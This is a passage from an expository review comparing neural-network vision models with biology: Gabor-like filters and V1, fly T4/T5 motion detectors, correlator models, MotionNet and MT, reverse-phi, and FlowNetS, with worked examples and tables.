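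The evidence for deeper layers is weaker than these errors suggest. Hadji and Wildes report no comparison with untrained networks, although the mathematics of convolution is the same before training. They also don't report rescaling the filters. If a filter's weights are typically about 0.01, a model that predicts zero everywhere already has an error of about 0.01. Many of the filters are also only 3 × 3 pixels, and nine numbers are easy to fit closely. Convolution can't be the whole cause, because sparse coding and ICA produced oriented filters without it.

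Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, saw no recognisable structure in the ordinary filters of deeper layers in some of the same networks, but they did find it in depthwise-separable networks. An ordinary convolutional filter combines all of a layer's channels at once, whereas a depthwise filter processes only one channel and a separate step then mixes the channels.

They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to describe each filter with a single number. More than a million filters of each size went into the training. They then converted a range of these numbers back into filters and labelled the recurring patterns by eye. Most resembled a difference of Gaussians, which is a centre-surround spot, or its first or second derivatives, which are edge-like and bar-like. The share of 7 × 7 filters that fitted one of the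 patterns varied between networks:

| Network | Filters classified |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 tiny | 97.3% |
| ConvNeXt tiny | 95.2% |
| HorNet tiny | 80.7% |
| MogaNet small | 78.9% |
| ConvMixer | 56.6% |

A filter counted as classified if its mismatch with a reconstructed pattern was below 0.3, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.7. At that threshold, the pattern accounts for about half of the variation across the filter, so the high percentages of classified filters don't mean that the shapes agree closely. Chance isn't a plausible explanation for the matches, though, because random noise in 49 pixels would almost never reach the threshold.

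These results also don't show that oriented filters appear at every layer. In ConvNeXt V2, round centre-surround filters were the most common pattern, followed by cross-shaped filters, which have no obvious counterpart in early vision and made up almost all of the recognised patterns in the last layer. Edge-like filters were less common, and bar-like filters were the rarest. Babaiee and colleagues left out each network's first layer because other researchers had already described its Gabor-like filters.

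Follow-up work has made the patterns look even less specific to a task. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2025), Babaiee and colleagues froze filters from networks trained on one dataset and found that they worked well on others. In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025), they reduced the thousands of filters in such networks to eight, and most of the rest were rescaled copies of these with a constant added. They report that networks converge on this set whatever the task or architecture.

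*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) then described the eight filters mathematically as smoothing followed by taking differences between neighbouring pixels. Replacing the learned filters of a reduced ConvNeXt with these idealised versions gave almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Smoothing and taking differences are among the most basic operations in image processing, so a retina and a network might both use them without sharing much else.

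### How closely the filters match V1

A patch of stripes can look like a simple cell's receptive field and still have the wrong proportions. Olshausen and Field measured two of them:

| | Learned patterns | Simple cells |
|---|---|---|
| Range of spatial frequencies (octaves) | 1.1 | About 1.5 |
| Length divided by width | 1.3 | About 2 |

An octave is a doubling of frequency. For ideal Gabor filters, a bandwidth of 1.1 octaves in the learned patterns and 1.5 in the cells means that the learned patterns have about 30% more stripes under the envelope. The standard deviation around both learned averages was 0.5, so the learned patterns and the cells probably overlap a good deal in bandwidth.

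A more obvious mismatch was that Bell and Sejnowski's filters were mostly very fine, whereas cells in the cortex cover several octaves of spatial frequency. When they applied ICA to Olshausen's images, which he and Field had already filtered to balance coarse and fine detail, the learned patterns covered a range of scales. Some of the agreement with V1 therefore depends on how the modeller prepares the photographs.

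A model can also match V1 on average and still lack some types of cell. In 2002, Dario Ringach fitted Gabor functions to the receptive fields of simple cells in macaque V1 and found many that were compact, blob-like and only broadly tuned for orientation. The original versions of sparse coding and ICA produced too few of these. Later sparse-coding models produced more. One of them, a network of spiking units, reproduced the full diversity of shapes using only information available at each synapse. The improvement came from changing the models' constraints, without adding a recognition task.

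A good Gabor fit doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of a neuron's responses. In 2019, Santiago Cadena and colleagues found that features from a convolutional network trained to recognise objects predicted the responses of macaque V1 neurons to images better than a bank of Gabor filters did. The best features came from several layers into the network rather than from its first layer. V1 neurons evidently do things that a single layer of oriented filters can't capture.

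This agrees with what Cao and Yamins reported, although Bowers and colleagues cite datasets that favour some classical models. But Cadena and colleagues also trained a convolutional network directly on the recordings, with no recognition task, and it predicted the neurons' responses about as well as the recognition network did. The advantage over Gabor filters may therefore come from having several nonlinear layers, which either kind of training can use. Recognition networks also predict neurons in the mouse's visual cortex poorly, so the task may be an explanation only in some species, if at all.

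### What this means for the three views

Models with no recognition task already learn realistic oriented filters, and some deep networks classify images well without them. Both findings are evidence against the view that hard tasks force the same solution, which implies that the filters should become more realistic as recognition becomes harder. The view could still be right about later processing in V1, where recognition networks make useful predictions.

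Sceptics are right that a Gabor-like filter is poor evidence of what a network was trained to do, or of how the rest of it works. They have more trouble explaining why the filters change systematically when someone changes the images or narrows a layer, since a chance resemblance would not change this way.

The intermediate view fits best if it is based on the right cause. Oriented filters seem to exist because photographs are full of edges and a sparse or independent code represents edges efficiently, while the number of units determines the stage at which they appear. This explanation for V1 also applies well to a sparse-coding model, which has the same goal built in. It applies less securely to AlexNet, which has no penalty for using many units at once. Pairwise statistics would allow AlexNet's filters to be spots or gratings instead of stripes. Clipping negative totals to zero after the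 first layer probably helps determine which pattern appears, because without it the next layer could undo any rotation of the filters. None of these experiments isolates the effect of clipping.

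## Which motion detector small networks arrive at

Clipping has a clearer effect in motion detection. Units that add and clip can't directly multiply two signals, as the textbook correlator does, so a trained network has to compare them in some other way. Small networks trained to estimate motion have ended up with detectors that resemble the fly's T4 and T5 cells more than they resemble the correlator. Those cells differ from the correlator in several ways.

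### The fly's own detector

At each point in the fly's field of view, four cells signal horizontal motion. One T4 cell responds most strongly to light edges moving left and another to light edges moving right, while two T5 cells do the same for dark edges. Cells further along the pathway subtract the signals for opposite directions.

The correlator compares two points, but each T4 or T5 cell receives signals from three neighbouring points. The central signal is fast, and the two flanking signals are slow. Light at the centre or at one flank excites a T4 cell, and light at the other flank inhibits it. Light has the opposite effects on a T5 cell, exciting it at one flank and inhibiting it at the centre and the other flank.

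Mano and colleagues, whose 2021 networks learned from moving natural scenes, list further properties that the classical models don't explain. T4 and T5 cells respond to some stationary edges, about a quarter as strongly as to an edge moving in the preferred direction. They also show opponent suppression, which means they respond less to a grating moving in the preferred direction when a second grating moves the opposite way. In natural scenes, the four cells tend not to be active at the same time.

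### Training a detector with three inputs

To test whether training on a motion task would produce these properties, Mano and colleagues took 241 panoramic photographs of natural scenes and blurred them about as much as a fly's eye does. They slid each photograph sideways past a ring of 72 simulated light detectors, 5° apart. The velocity varied around zero with a standard deviation of 100° per second, which is typical of a walking fly's turns, and its correlation with earlier values halved every 200 milliseconds. If the velocity had been constant, old signals would have been as useful as recent ones. The network had to estimate the current velocity from the last 300 milliseconds of signals at three neighbouring detectors.

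They compared three types of unit:

- The linear-nonlinear (LN) unit filters each of the three signals in time, adds the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero.
- The LNLN unit also clips each filtered signal before adding them.
- The synaptic unit treats the clipped signals as electrical conductances c₁, c₂ and c₃ in a cell's membrane. It computes (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃)/(1 + c₁ + c₂ + c₃) and then clips the result.

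Each type includes the previous one as a special case. An LNLN unit behaves like an LN unit if large constants keep its first stage from clipping, and a synaptic unit behaves like an LNLN unit if its conductances are so small that the denominator stays close to 1. In principle, the more complex units can do at least as well as the simpler ones.

Every unit had a partner with the same weights but with left and right exchanged, and the model subtracted the partner's output. Most models contained two such pairs, A and B, and gave the estimate

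a(A₊ − A₋) + b(B₊ − B₋).

This design guarantees a leftward detector for every rightward one. To check whether the arrangement would arise from training alone, Mano and colleagues also trained four units with separate filters. The best solutions always included two mirror-image pairs with their outputs subtracted, probably because the training data contained a mirror-image copy of every moving scene.

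Finally, they added noise in two places. Input noise added random amounts to the detectors' signals, as happens in real photoreceptors. Output noise multiplied each unit's output by a random factor that averaged 1. If the output noise had been added instead, a network could have made it negligible by making its outputs enormous and scaling them down afterwards.

### A split into light and dark

For each combination of settings, Mano and colleagues trained 50 networks from different starting weights and analysed the nine that performed best. They did not consider resemblance to the fly when choosing these nine. But the results describe good solutions rather than typical ones, and some of the other runs may have got stuck at poorer solutions.

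With strong noise, all three types of unit developed one pair like T4 and one like T5, although nothing in the training required this split. Each unit had a fast central filter that responded to changes in brightness, and slow flanking filters of opposite sign. Each responded strongly to one direction of motion and one type of edge, and also to the same stationary edges as the corresponding fly cell. The four units were seldom active together.

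The learned filters were faster than the measured ones, possibly because the measurements relied on calcium indicators, which respond slowly. One flanking filter also began with a brief response of the wrong sign, though its later response was 10 to 15 times larger. The LNLN and synaptic units reproduced opponent suppression, but LN units can't. Adding a second grating makes an LN unit's total swing further up and down, and clipping removes only the negative part, so the average output can't fall.

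LN networks that Mano and colleagues trained on smooth gratings, whose light and dark halves are mirror images, also developed separate detectors for light and dark. The same split appeared when the networks had to report only the direction of motion, and when an S-shaped curve replaced clipping. Photographs of natural scenes contain a few very bright points and many slightly dark ones, and this imbalance might help explain why separate detectors are useful, but the split does not require it.

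The number of pairs mattered more. With little noise, the LN network explained more than twice as much of the variation in velocity with two pairs as with one. Third, fourth and fifth pairs added less. If extra cells take substantial resources, this may be why the fly has two types of motion detector rather than one or three.

### How units that only add and clip can detect motion

A stripped-down version of the LN network shows what the second pair contributes. Let h be the rate at which brightness rises at the centre, and let g be the brightness at the left flank minus the brightness at the right, with both scaled to plain numbers. Rightward motion makes g and h the same sign, as in the gradient rule. The weight k sets how much the flanks count compared with the centre:

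| Unit | Output |
|---|---|
| Light edges, rightward | max(0, kg + h) |
| Light edges, leftward | max(0, −kg + h) |
| Dark edges, rightward | max(0, −kg − h) |
| Dark edges, leftward | max(0, kg − h) |

For any number x, max(0, x) + max(0, −x) is its absolute value. Adding the two rightward outputs and subtracting the two leftward ones therefore gives

**|kg + h| − |kg − h|.**

This is positive for rightward motion and negative for leftward motion, whether the edge is light or dark. With squares in place of absolute values, it would equal 4kgh, the product that a correlator computes on average. The four units produce an output with the same sign as that product, without multiplying.

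With only the light-edge pair and k = 1, a dark edge for which g and h are equal in size would produce no output. The second pair covers the inputs the first clips. This explains the split without assuming any difference between light and dark in the scenes, and it agrees with Mano and colleagues' explanation that a system with only one kind of unit would miss roughly half of all inputs.

### Why noisy outputs make each unit more selective

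The networks trained with little noise also estimated velocity, but their units were much less like the fly's. A typical unit responded strongly to light edges moving in one direction and dark edges moving in the other. These edges have the same layout, since a light edge moving right and a dark edge moving left both have their bright side on the left. The unit responded mainly to this layout, with only a small difference between directions, and the network used subtraction to remove the part of the response that was the same for both directions.

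The stripped-down version does the same when k is large. Take k = 10 and a light edge moving right, with g = h = 1:

1. The rightward light-edge unit gives 10 + 1 = 11.
2. The leftward dark-edge unit gives 10 − 1 = 9, because the layout also suits a dark edge moving left.
3. The other two units give zero, so the network's output is 11 − 9 = 2.
4. Output noise multiplies the 11 and the 9 by separate random factors. If the factors have a standard deviation of 10%, the two errors are typically 1.1 and 0.9.
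5. Subtraction cancels what the two outputs share, but it can't cancel independent errors. Together they come to √(1.1² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.4, which is most of the answer.
6. Making every output larger doesn't help, because the noise grows in proportion.

With k = 1, the leftward dark-edge unit gives nothing, and there is almost no noise to cancel:

| Light edge moving right | k = 10 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
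| Rightward light-edge unit | 11 | 2 |
| Leftward dark-edge unit | 9 | 0 |
| Network output | 2 | 2 |
| Typical error with 10% noise | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Typical error with 100% noise | 14 | 2 |

A large k still has an advantage when the outputs are reliable. The magnitude of the network's output is twice the smaller of k|g| and |h|. For a given edge, the output with k = 1 stops growing once |h| exceeds |g|, so the network can't distinguish medium speeds from high ones. With k = 10, the output keeps growing up to ten times that speed. Training with noisy outputs reduces this range but makes the units selective before any subtraction.

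The same arithmetic explains the responses to stationary edges. When nothing moves, h = 0, and the rightward light-edge unit gives 10 if k = 10 but only 1 if k = 1. In the trained networks, too, adding output noise weakened the responses to stationary edges. Input noise instead lengthened the filters, because averaging over time reduces random errors. Averaging for more than about 200 milliseconds doesn't help, since the velocity will have changed by then.

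This is good evidence for the intermediate view of convergence, because when Mano and colleagues changed one constraint, a particular feature changed with it. Those who think hard tasks force one solution predict that noisier training should bring networks closer to the fly, and the result supports that prediction too.

But Mano and colleagues chose the noise level, and their main comparison with the fly used output noise with a standard deviation as large as the average output. Electrical recordings from T4 and T5 cells suggest less noise, with responses about ten times larger than the variation between trials and about twice as large as the variation between cells. Mano and colleagues note that later steps, such as neurotransmitter release, could add more. Their input noise is easier to defend, because the noise in fly photoreceptors is well below the level they used in bright light and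 well above it in dim light.

Networks trained with strong noise also worked reasonably well when the noise was weak, but networks trained with weak noise did very poorly when it was strong. A fly that faces both noise levels might therefore do best with the noise-resistant design, even if its cells are usually more reliable than the model's units.

### What the modellers supplied

The fly's anatomy supplied part of the match:

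| Feature | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Three inputs, 5° apart | Built in |
| Clipping | Built in |
| Mirror-image pairs and their subtraction | Built in, but also emerged when left free |
| Two pairs of units | Built in, though the gain in accuracy supports the choice |
| Fast centre, slow flanks of opposite sign | Emerged |
| Separate light-edge and dark-edge units | Emerged |
| Responses to stationary edges | Emerged |
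| Strong preference for one direction | Emerged only with high output noise |
| Opponent suppression | Emerged only in units that clip their inputs first |

The best networks used neither of two conceivable alternatives to the emergent filters. One was to use three filters of the same sign, with delays of τ, 2τ and 3τ. These could also detect motion in one direction, because the three signals would arrive together and push the total above a threshold. The other was for the two pairs to specialise in fast and slow motion instead of light and dark.

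The models also omit much of the real circuit, including feedback, adaptation to changing light and the several kinds of neuron that carry signals from a single point. Models of the whole visual pathway include far more of the wiring, which makes it harder to tell what the training contributed.

### Three inputs from a different objective

Bahroun, Sengupta and Chklovskii (2019), in *A Similarity-preserving Neural Network Trained on Transformed Images Recapitulates Salient Features*, trained a motion detector without telling it any velocities. They showed the network pairs of successive frames, each a row of five pixels that had shifted by a fraction of a pixel. For each pair of frames, they multiplied the change in brightness at every pixel by the brightness at every pixel, which gives a list of 25 products. Training then sought outputs that were similar for frame pairs with similar lists,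 by minimising

**Σ (χ<sub>t</sub> · χ<sub>s</sub> − θ<sub>t</sub> · θ<sub>s</sub>)²,**

where χ<sub>t</sub> is the list of products at time t, θ<sub>t</sub> is the network's output, and the sum runs over all pairs of times t and s.

Call three neighbouring pixels A, B and C, and mark their earlier values with a prime. To a good approximation, the trained network computed

(B − B′)(C − A),

which is the change at the centre multiplied by the difference between the flanks. These are the quantities h and g again, apart from a sign. The same structure appeared with more than five pixels and with moving gratings. When Bahroun and colleagues required the outputs to be positive, the network developed one detector for each direction.

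The multiplication was built in, since the network received products as inputs. But the network learned to use three points, because it could have given weight to any of the 25 products. This makes the three-point arrangement more convincing than Mano and colleagues' networks alone would, since those networks had only those three points to use.

A single detector of this kind differs from a correlator, but the summed output of a row of them equals that of a row of correlators, apart from a few terms at the ends. Multiplying out the brackets gives BC − AB − B′C + AB′ for each detector. Each detector's BC cancels the −AB of its neighbour to the right, whose left and central pixels are this detector's B and C. When the remaining terms are grouped by pairs of neighbouring pixels, each pair contributes AB′ − A′B, which is the output of a correlator.

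Bahroun and colleagues point out that, until recently, most experiments on fly motion vision measured either behaviour or the responses of the large neurons that sum signals from across the eye. Those experiments could confirm the correlator's predictions even if no single cell in the fly computed a correlation between two points. Experiments on T4 cells have given conflicting results about whether the cells multiply or add their inputs, although adding followed by clipping can have a similar effect to multiplying.

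### What natural scenes add

The motion models that Fitzgerald and Clark optimised for natural scenes give a different reason for separating light from dark. They started with a correlator, which already multiplies signals of either sign, so it had no clipped inputs to recover. They split its delayed and undelayed signals into light and dark parts, which gives four possible products. Adding all four with equal weight reproduces the original correlator.

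Equal weights were a poor choice. By itself, the product of the dark parts of the delayed and undelayed signals estimated velocity better than the whole correlator did. The products that used the light part of the delayed signal estimated it poorly. Choosing the weights for accuracy made the model sensitive to correlations among three signals, which carry information about motion only because light and dark are not symmetric in natural scenes.

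The two results are compatible. Units that clip need separate light and dark channels to avoid ignoring half their inputs, even when the stimulus is symmetric. Once a network has both channels, it can weight them differently to take advantage of the asymmetry of natural scenes.

Fitzgerald and Clark also found that a model that could combine signals from three neighbouring points in complicated ways was a little more accurate than the average of two neighbouring two-point models. It was also the first of their models to predict a clear difference in how strongly flies turn in response to three-point patterns of opposite sign, a difference that real flies show.

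Clark and Fitzgerald describe a similar result for mammals. In *Emergence of direction-selective retinal cell types in task-optimized deep learning models*, Murray, Wang and Lynch (2022) constrained a convolutional network with the connectivity of the mouse retina and trained it to classify the motion of random dots. Some units came to resemble starburst amacrine cells, and others the direction-selective ganglion cells that collect their signals. Since the connectivity was built in, the result suggests that training can produce the right responses in the cells of a known circuit, but not that it would discover the circuit.

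### Eight ways to detect a moving bar

A different task or different components can also lead to a completely different motion detector. *Machine learning discovers numerous new computational principles supporting elementary motion detection* (Poleg-Polsky, 2026) used a genetic algorithm to search for detectors. The algorithm makes small random changes to a model and keeps the best version in each generation. The models simulated a retinal ganglion cell with 100 excitatory inputs in four groups, and had to respond more strongly to a bar moving in one direction than in others, at five speeds. A selectivity of 0% means no preference, and 100% means a response to the preferred direction only.

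Poleg-Polsky controlled which properties could differ between the groups of inputs:

| What could differ | Average selectivity |
|---|---|
| Speed of response | 23.8% |
| Size of receptive field | 22.1% |
| Orientation of receptive field | 21.2% |
| Strength of connection | 7.4% |
| Nothing | 2.4% |

When the inputs could differ only in response speed, all 100 runs arrived at the correlator's arrangement, with slower inputs on the side that a bar moving in the preferred direction reaches first. When the inputs could differ only in size, the search produced a detector whose inputs all had the same delay, with receptive fields that were nearly aligned at one edge and staggered at the other. A bar from the aligned side activated all the fields at about the same time, while a bar from the other side reached the largest field first and the smallest last. This design also stayed selective when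 the bar's speed fluctuated.

Adding inhibitory inputs and letting every property vary raised selectivity to 73.1%. Many of the best of these models reversed the textbook circuits, with slower excitation on the side that the preferred motion reaches last, and inhibition that came before excitation instead of after it. Poleg-Polsky sorted the solutions from all the searches into eight basic strategies. Four were new, and the others included the correlator and the Barlow-Levick detector. The same strategies appeared in a model of a cortical neuron with quite different wiring.

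This result means that direction selectivity alone is not enough to infer a mechanism. It is weaker evidence against the view that hard tasks force one solution, because detecting the direction of a single bar on a blank background is easy. The models did not have to estimate the velocity of a natural scene, and some of the eight strategies might fail at that.

The search also shows that a standard experiment, flashing bars at random places and recording from the output cell, can miss the mechanism. In Poleg-Polsky's simulations, this method revealed a slanted pattern in space and time for detectors based on timing, but nothing distinctive for detectors based on receptive field size. Identifying the size-based detectors required recordings from the input cells.

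### What counts as rediscovering the correlator

Clark and Fitzgerald describe the correlator as the simplest approximation to a wide range of motion detectors. Nearly any detector whose response varies smoothly with its inputs, including the Barlow-Levick detector, will behave somewhat like a correlator when its signals are weak, so we learn little from finding that a trained network does too.

Clipping has a sharp corner at zero. In the stripped-down network, doubling the contrast doubles both g and h, which doubles the output, whereas a correlator's output would quadruple. Averaging over input noise smooths the corner. When the noise is much larger than the signal, the average of |kg + h| − |kg − h| becomes proportional to gh, so doubling the contrast quadruples the average output. The same network can therefore match a correlator's responses in dim light and differ from them in bright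 light.

A small network can match the correlator in its average response to weak signals, or in the total over many detectors, even if no single unit does. The units that Mano and colleagues trained have three inputs instead of two, and they add and clip instead of multiplying. An explanation based on T4 and T5 cells fits these units better than the textbook model does.

The two explanations also predict different effects of damage. In the stripped-down network with k = 1, deleting the dark-edge pair abolishes the response to a dark edge moving right (g = h = −1) and leaves the response to a light edge moving right unchanged. In a correlator, any damage affects light and dark edges equally, because the circuit multiplies two signals that both change sign when light and dark are exchanged, so their product stays the same.

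## What networks trained on moving photographs share with primate cortex

Primates analyse motion in stages. Many neurons in V1 respond to an edge or stripe moving in one direction within a small patch of the scene. They send signals to the middle temporal area (MT), whose neurons combine these signals over larger patches. In *But Still It Moves*, Rideaux and Welchman (2020) trained MotionNet, a small network with layers corresponding to V1 and MT, to find out which properties of these neurons come from the images that animals see.

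Rideaux and Welchman trained MotionNet on 64,000 short clips made from 200 greyscale photographs. Each clip showed a photograph sliding behind a window of 32 × 32 pixels for six frames, in one of eight directions and at one of eight speeds between 0.8 and 3.8 pixels per frame. There were 1,000 clips for each of the 64 velocities. The network's first layer had 128 filters, each covering 6 × 6 pixels and all six frames, followed by clipping. Its output layer had one unit for each velocity, and the most active unit gave the network's answer.

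MotionNet identified the velocity of about 80% of new clips, compared with 1.6% for guessing. It did so for about half the clips from a realistic film of a drive through a city. Its filters began as random noise and became Gabor filters that extend through time, much like the slanted filters of the motion energy model.

### Why horizontal and vertical motion get more units

In mouse V1, more neurons prefer the cardinal directions (up, down, left and right) than the oblique ones. MotionNet developed the same bias, even though its training clips moved in all eight directions equally often. Animals may see more cardinal motion, because they walk on level ground and objects fall, but MotionNet's result suggests that the bias doesn't require this.

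Rideaux and Welchman suspected the photographs, which contain more horizontal and vertical edges than oblique ones. An edge that slides along its own length changes nothing in the image, so a vertical edge is most informative about horizontal motion. To test this idea, they trained ten networks on each of several sets of clips, keeping the directions of motion equally common:

| Training clips | Directions that most first-layer units preferred |
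|---|---|
| Photographs | Cardinal |
| The same photographs, rotated by 45° | Oblique |
| Round dots | No bias |
| Dots stretched along cardinal axes | Cardinal |
| Dots stretched along oblique axes | Oblique |

Only the images changed, and the bias followed the orientation of their content every time. This is strong evidence for the kind of explanation proposed in the intermediate view. It doesn't rule out that animals also see more cardinal motion and that this adds to the bias in their brains.

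MotionNet also led to a new prediction about the brain. Its output units for fast motion were more selective for direction than those for slow motion, because slow clips that move in different directions look alike. If two copies of a photograph start together and move in directions 45° apart, by the sixth frame they are only 3 pixels apart at the slowest speed, but more than 14 at the fastest. Rideaux and Welchman then reanalysed recordings from 48 MT neurons in macaques and found the same relationship, with a correlation of −0.45 between preferred speed and the width of direction tuning.

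### Why faint patterns seem slow

People judge a low-contrast grating to be moving more slowly than a high-contrast one at the same speed. The usual explanation, which is Bayesian, is that low contrast makes the evidence poor, so people, like Potters and Bialek's estimator, favor the low speeds that are most common. MotionNet made the same error, although slow and fast clips were equally common in its training.

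The error comes from the constant that each unit adds to its weighted inputs. Suppose a fast grating of contrast C makes the "fast" unit output 4C and the "slow" unit output 2C + 1. At full contrast (C = 1), the fast unit's output is larger, 4 to 3. At a contrast of 0.2, the slow unit's output is larger, 1.4 to 0.8, because its constant doesn't shrink with contrast. MotionNet's learned constants also favoured slow speeds.

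They did so because of a property of photographs. Neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness, so a slowly moving window sees little variation over six frames, while a fast one passes over more varied parts of the scene. Low contrast is therefore a sign of slow motion. It is a weak sign, since the correlation between speed and contrast was only 0.19 across 5,000 clips, but changing it changed the network:

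- When Rideaux and Welchman adjusted the clips so that slow ones had more contrast than fast ones, the constants favoured fast speeds, and faint gratings seemed faster.
- Blurring the photographs, which makes neighbouring points more similar, strengthened the bias towards slow speeds. Sharpening them weakened it.
- Networks that saw mostly slow clips and networks that saw mostly fast clips both judged faint gratings to be slower.

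Eight people then compared a reference grating with one of lower contrast or with one whose speed jittered from frame to frame around the same average. Jitter made their judgements even less consistent than low contrast did, so if people fall back on an expectation of slow motion whenever the evidence is poor, jitter should have reduced the perceived speed more. But low contrast made the grating seem slower, while jitter had no significant effect, and the difference between the two conditions was significant.

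The experiment tested eight people, so it could have missed a modest effect of jitter. A defender of the Bayesian account could also argue that jitter makes answers inconsistent without making each measurement of speed less trustworthy. Still, an explanation drawn from the network was applied to the brain and led to an experiment that could have contradicted it.

People also underestimate the speed of a cloud of dots when some of the dots move at random. A successor to MotionNet made the same error simply because it averaged the random dots, whose net velocity is zero, with the rest. The human error may therefore not be further evidence that people expect slow motion.

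### Leaving the MT-like layer free

Each of MotionNet's output units had to represent one velocity, so the modellers had largely decided what its "MT" would be like. Rideaux and Welchman (2021), in *Exploring and explaining properties of motion processing in biological brains*, removed this constraint. Their network, MotionNetxy, had 64 filters in its first layer, then 64 units with no assigned role, and two outputs for horizontal and vertical velocity. They trained ten copies.

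A standard test for MT neurons uses plaids, which are two overlaid gratings moving in different directions. People usually see a single pattern moving in a third direction. V1 neurons respond to the motion of the separate gratings, whereas some MT neurons respond to the motion of the whole pattern. All of MotionNet's MT units responded to the motion of the whole pattern. MotionNetxy's first layer responded only to the separate gratings, like V1, and its free layer contained units of both types, like MT.

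Rideaux and Welchman suggest that the mixture of types is useful, because the units that followed the separate gratings were more precise when only one grating was present. But according to the published equations, both the free layer and the outputs add up their inputs without clipping. If that is right, the task can't determine what each unit in the layer does. Someone could replace the 64 units with 64 different weighted sums of them, adjust the output weights to compensate, and get exactly the same velocity estimates. The mixture of types would then depend on how training happened to proceed.

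The connections between the layers differed from a popular model of the brain, in which each V1 neuron most strongly excites the MT neurons that share its preferred direction. In MotionNet, the average weights were mostly inhibitory, with two peaks 90° to either side of the V1 unit's preferred direction. A V1 unit's preference better predicted which MT units it inhibited most than which it excited most. MotionNetxy had a similar pattern, with more excitation. The V1 units therefore worked largely by ruling out velocities. This is still a prediction about the brain, because nobody has measured enough connections between V1 and MT to test it.

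### Reverse-phi

If a pattern steps to the right and its contrast reverses at the same moment, so that light and dark swap, people see it move to the left, an illusion called reverse-phi. Flies turn the wrong way when they see it, and neurons in macaque V1 and MT reverse their preferred directions.

The correlator predicts the illusion. Measure brightness relative to the average, so that light is positive and dark is negative, and let the delay equal the time between two frames. The delayed signals L′ and R′ then come from the first frame, and L and R from the second. Reversing the contrast of the second frame changes the signs of L and R only, and the output becomes

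L′(−R) − (−L)R′ = −(L′R − LR′).

Each product has one factor from each frame, so each changes sign. The output keeps its size but indicates the opposite direction. If contrast reversed at every frame and the delay were two frames long, the two reversals would cancel and the illusion would disappear.

The simplified clipping network from the previous section, with k = 1, reaches the same result without multiplying. In the first frame, a row of positions has brightness +1 up to position 3 and −1 from position 4 onwards. In the second frame, the edge has moved one place to the right, so position 4 now has brightness +1. As before, h is the change at the centre of each detector, and g is its left flank minus its right flank. The flanks respond slowly, so g comes from the first frame.

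| | Normal step | Step with contrast reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the detector with a net response | 4 | 3 |
| g | +2 | +2 |
| h | +2 | −2 |
| Unit responsible | Light edges, rightward | Dark edges, leftward |
| Total output of the row | +4 | −4 |

After the reversal, position 3 has a light area on its left and has just turned dark. The same thing happens when a dark edge arrives from the right, so the unit for leftward dark edges responds. A row of correlators also gives +4 and −4 for these frames, but in the clipping network a different unit responds in each case.

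MotionNetxy's units also reversed their preferences in both layers. The network overestimated the speed of reverse-phi motion when it was slow and underestimated it when it was fast. This might happen because reversing a grating's contrast is the same as shifting it by half a period. If the period is 8 pixels, a contrast-reversed step of 1 pixel to the right is identical to a normal step of 3 pixels to the left, and a contrast-reversed step of 3 pixels to the right is identical to a normal step of 1 pixel to the left. Rideaux and Welchman found a related effect when they simulated edges and clipped filters. As the steps got longer, the responses of rightward and leftward filters diverged for normal motion but converged for reverse-phi motion. A thesis and a conference abstract report similar speed errors in people, but this needs a proper test.

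Reverse-phi is a match in responses only, since the correlator, the motion energy model and a clipping network all reproduce it.

An account at this level can still help find a network's weaknesses. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* used the correlator to find one in a network with the fly's wiring. A decoder attached to the network judged whether an approaching object would hit the observer. Without using the network, the researchers designed a surface texture for the object that minimised the correlator's output. With this texture, the decoder's estimated probability of a hit fell to about 0.3, whereas it stayed above 0.8 for textures that raised the correlator's output. Textures optimised directly to fool the decoder had also reversed the correlator's output. The experiment used only one network, which combined two trained ones so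 that every T4 and T5 subtype had the correct direction selectivity.

### What the labels "V1" and "MT" assume

Rideaux and Welchman named their layers after brain areas because of the layers' order, but the names imply similarities that the experiments did not test. The "V1" filters take pixels directly, with no retina or thalamus in between. Both networks lack feedback and eye movements. MotionNetxy's filters are as strong in the oldest frame as in the newest, whereas the receptive fields of real V1 neurons fade over time. Rideaux and Welchman attribute this difference to the training clips, in which everything moved at a constant velocity.

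In the free layer, units that responded to whole patterns also tended to be tuned to speed itself, with a correlation of 0.72. Recordings from macaque MT had not shown this relationship. The recorded neurons may have covered too narrow a range to reveal it, or the layer may differ from MT.

The label also implies that MT gets its information about direction from V1. MotionNetxy's second layer has no delays or memory of its own, so it can only recombine motion signals that the first layer has already computed. However, the Institute of Neuroscience's *Beyond Inheritance*, describing research from March 2026, reports that MT and the neighbouring area MST compute the direction of fast motion themselves, using their larger receptive fields, instead of inheriting it from V1. If so, the network's second layer lacks one of MT's main functions.

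### Looking for Gabor filters in an engineer's network

Unlike MotionNet, which was designed with the brain in mind, FlowNetS was built by engineers to estimate optical flow, the motion at every point between two video frames. They trained it on artificial scenes in which pictures of chairs moved across photographs. In *How Do Neural Networks Estimate Optical Flow?* (2020), de Jong, Paredes-Vallés and de Croon examined it as neuroscientists examine V1, by showing it drifting gratings and fitting Gabor filters to its responses.

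They concentrated on the deepest layer before the network starts to build its flow map. Of the 1,024 filters there, 592 responded to the gratings. A Gabor filter in space and time, followed by clipping, described most of these responses well. Some of the tuning was also close to that of macaque neurons:

| Median bandwidth | FlowNetS | Macaque visual cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial frequency | 1.36 octaves | 1.4 octaves |
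| Orientation | 52° | 65° |

The bandwidth analysis left out the worst-fitting quarter of the filters. AlexNet's first layer has many Gabor-like filters, but FlowNetS's first layer had the worst fit, with an average error about three times as large as in layers three to six. A layer's depth in FlowNetS is therefore a poor guide to the brain area it resembles.

Testing with gratings also could not distinguish an expansion filter from an ordinary Gabor filter. When de Jong and colleagues tried expanding and rotating patterns, about 15% of the active filters responded more strongly to expansion or contraction than to straight motion, and about 45% responded more strongly to rotation. The figure for rotation may be too high, because the outer parts of a rotating pattern move very fast. Neuroscientists often classify neurons with the same kind of grating, so they may miss these preferences too.

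The training images also influenced the filters. Many responded best to stripes about 200 pixels wide, which was the average size of the chairs, although also close to half the width of the filters' receptive fields. In *The influence of realistic optic flow and ecological self-motion statistics*, Lyon and Layton (2025) found that networks trained on realistic scenes matched neurons in MSTd, a primate area involved in sensing self-motion, more closely than networks trained on sparse dots.

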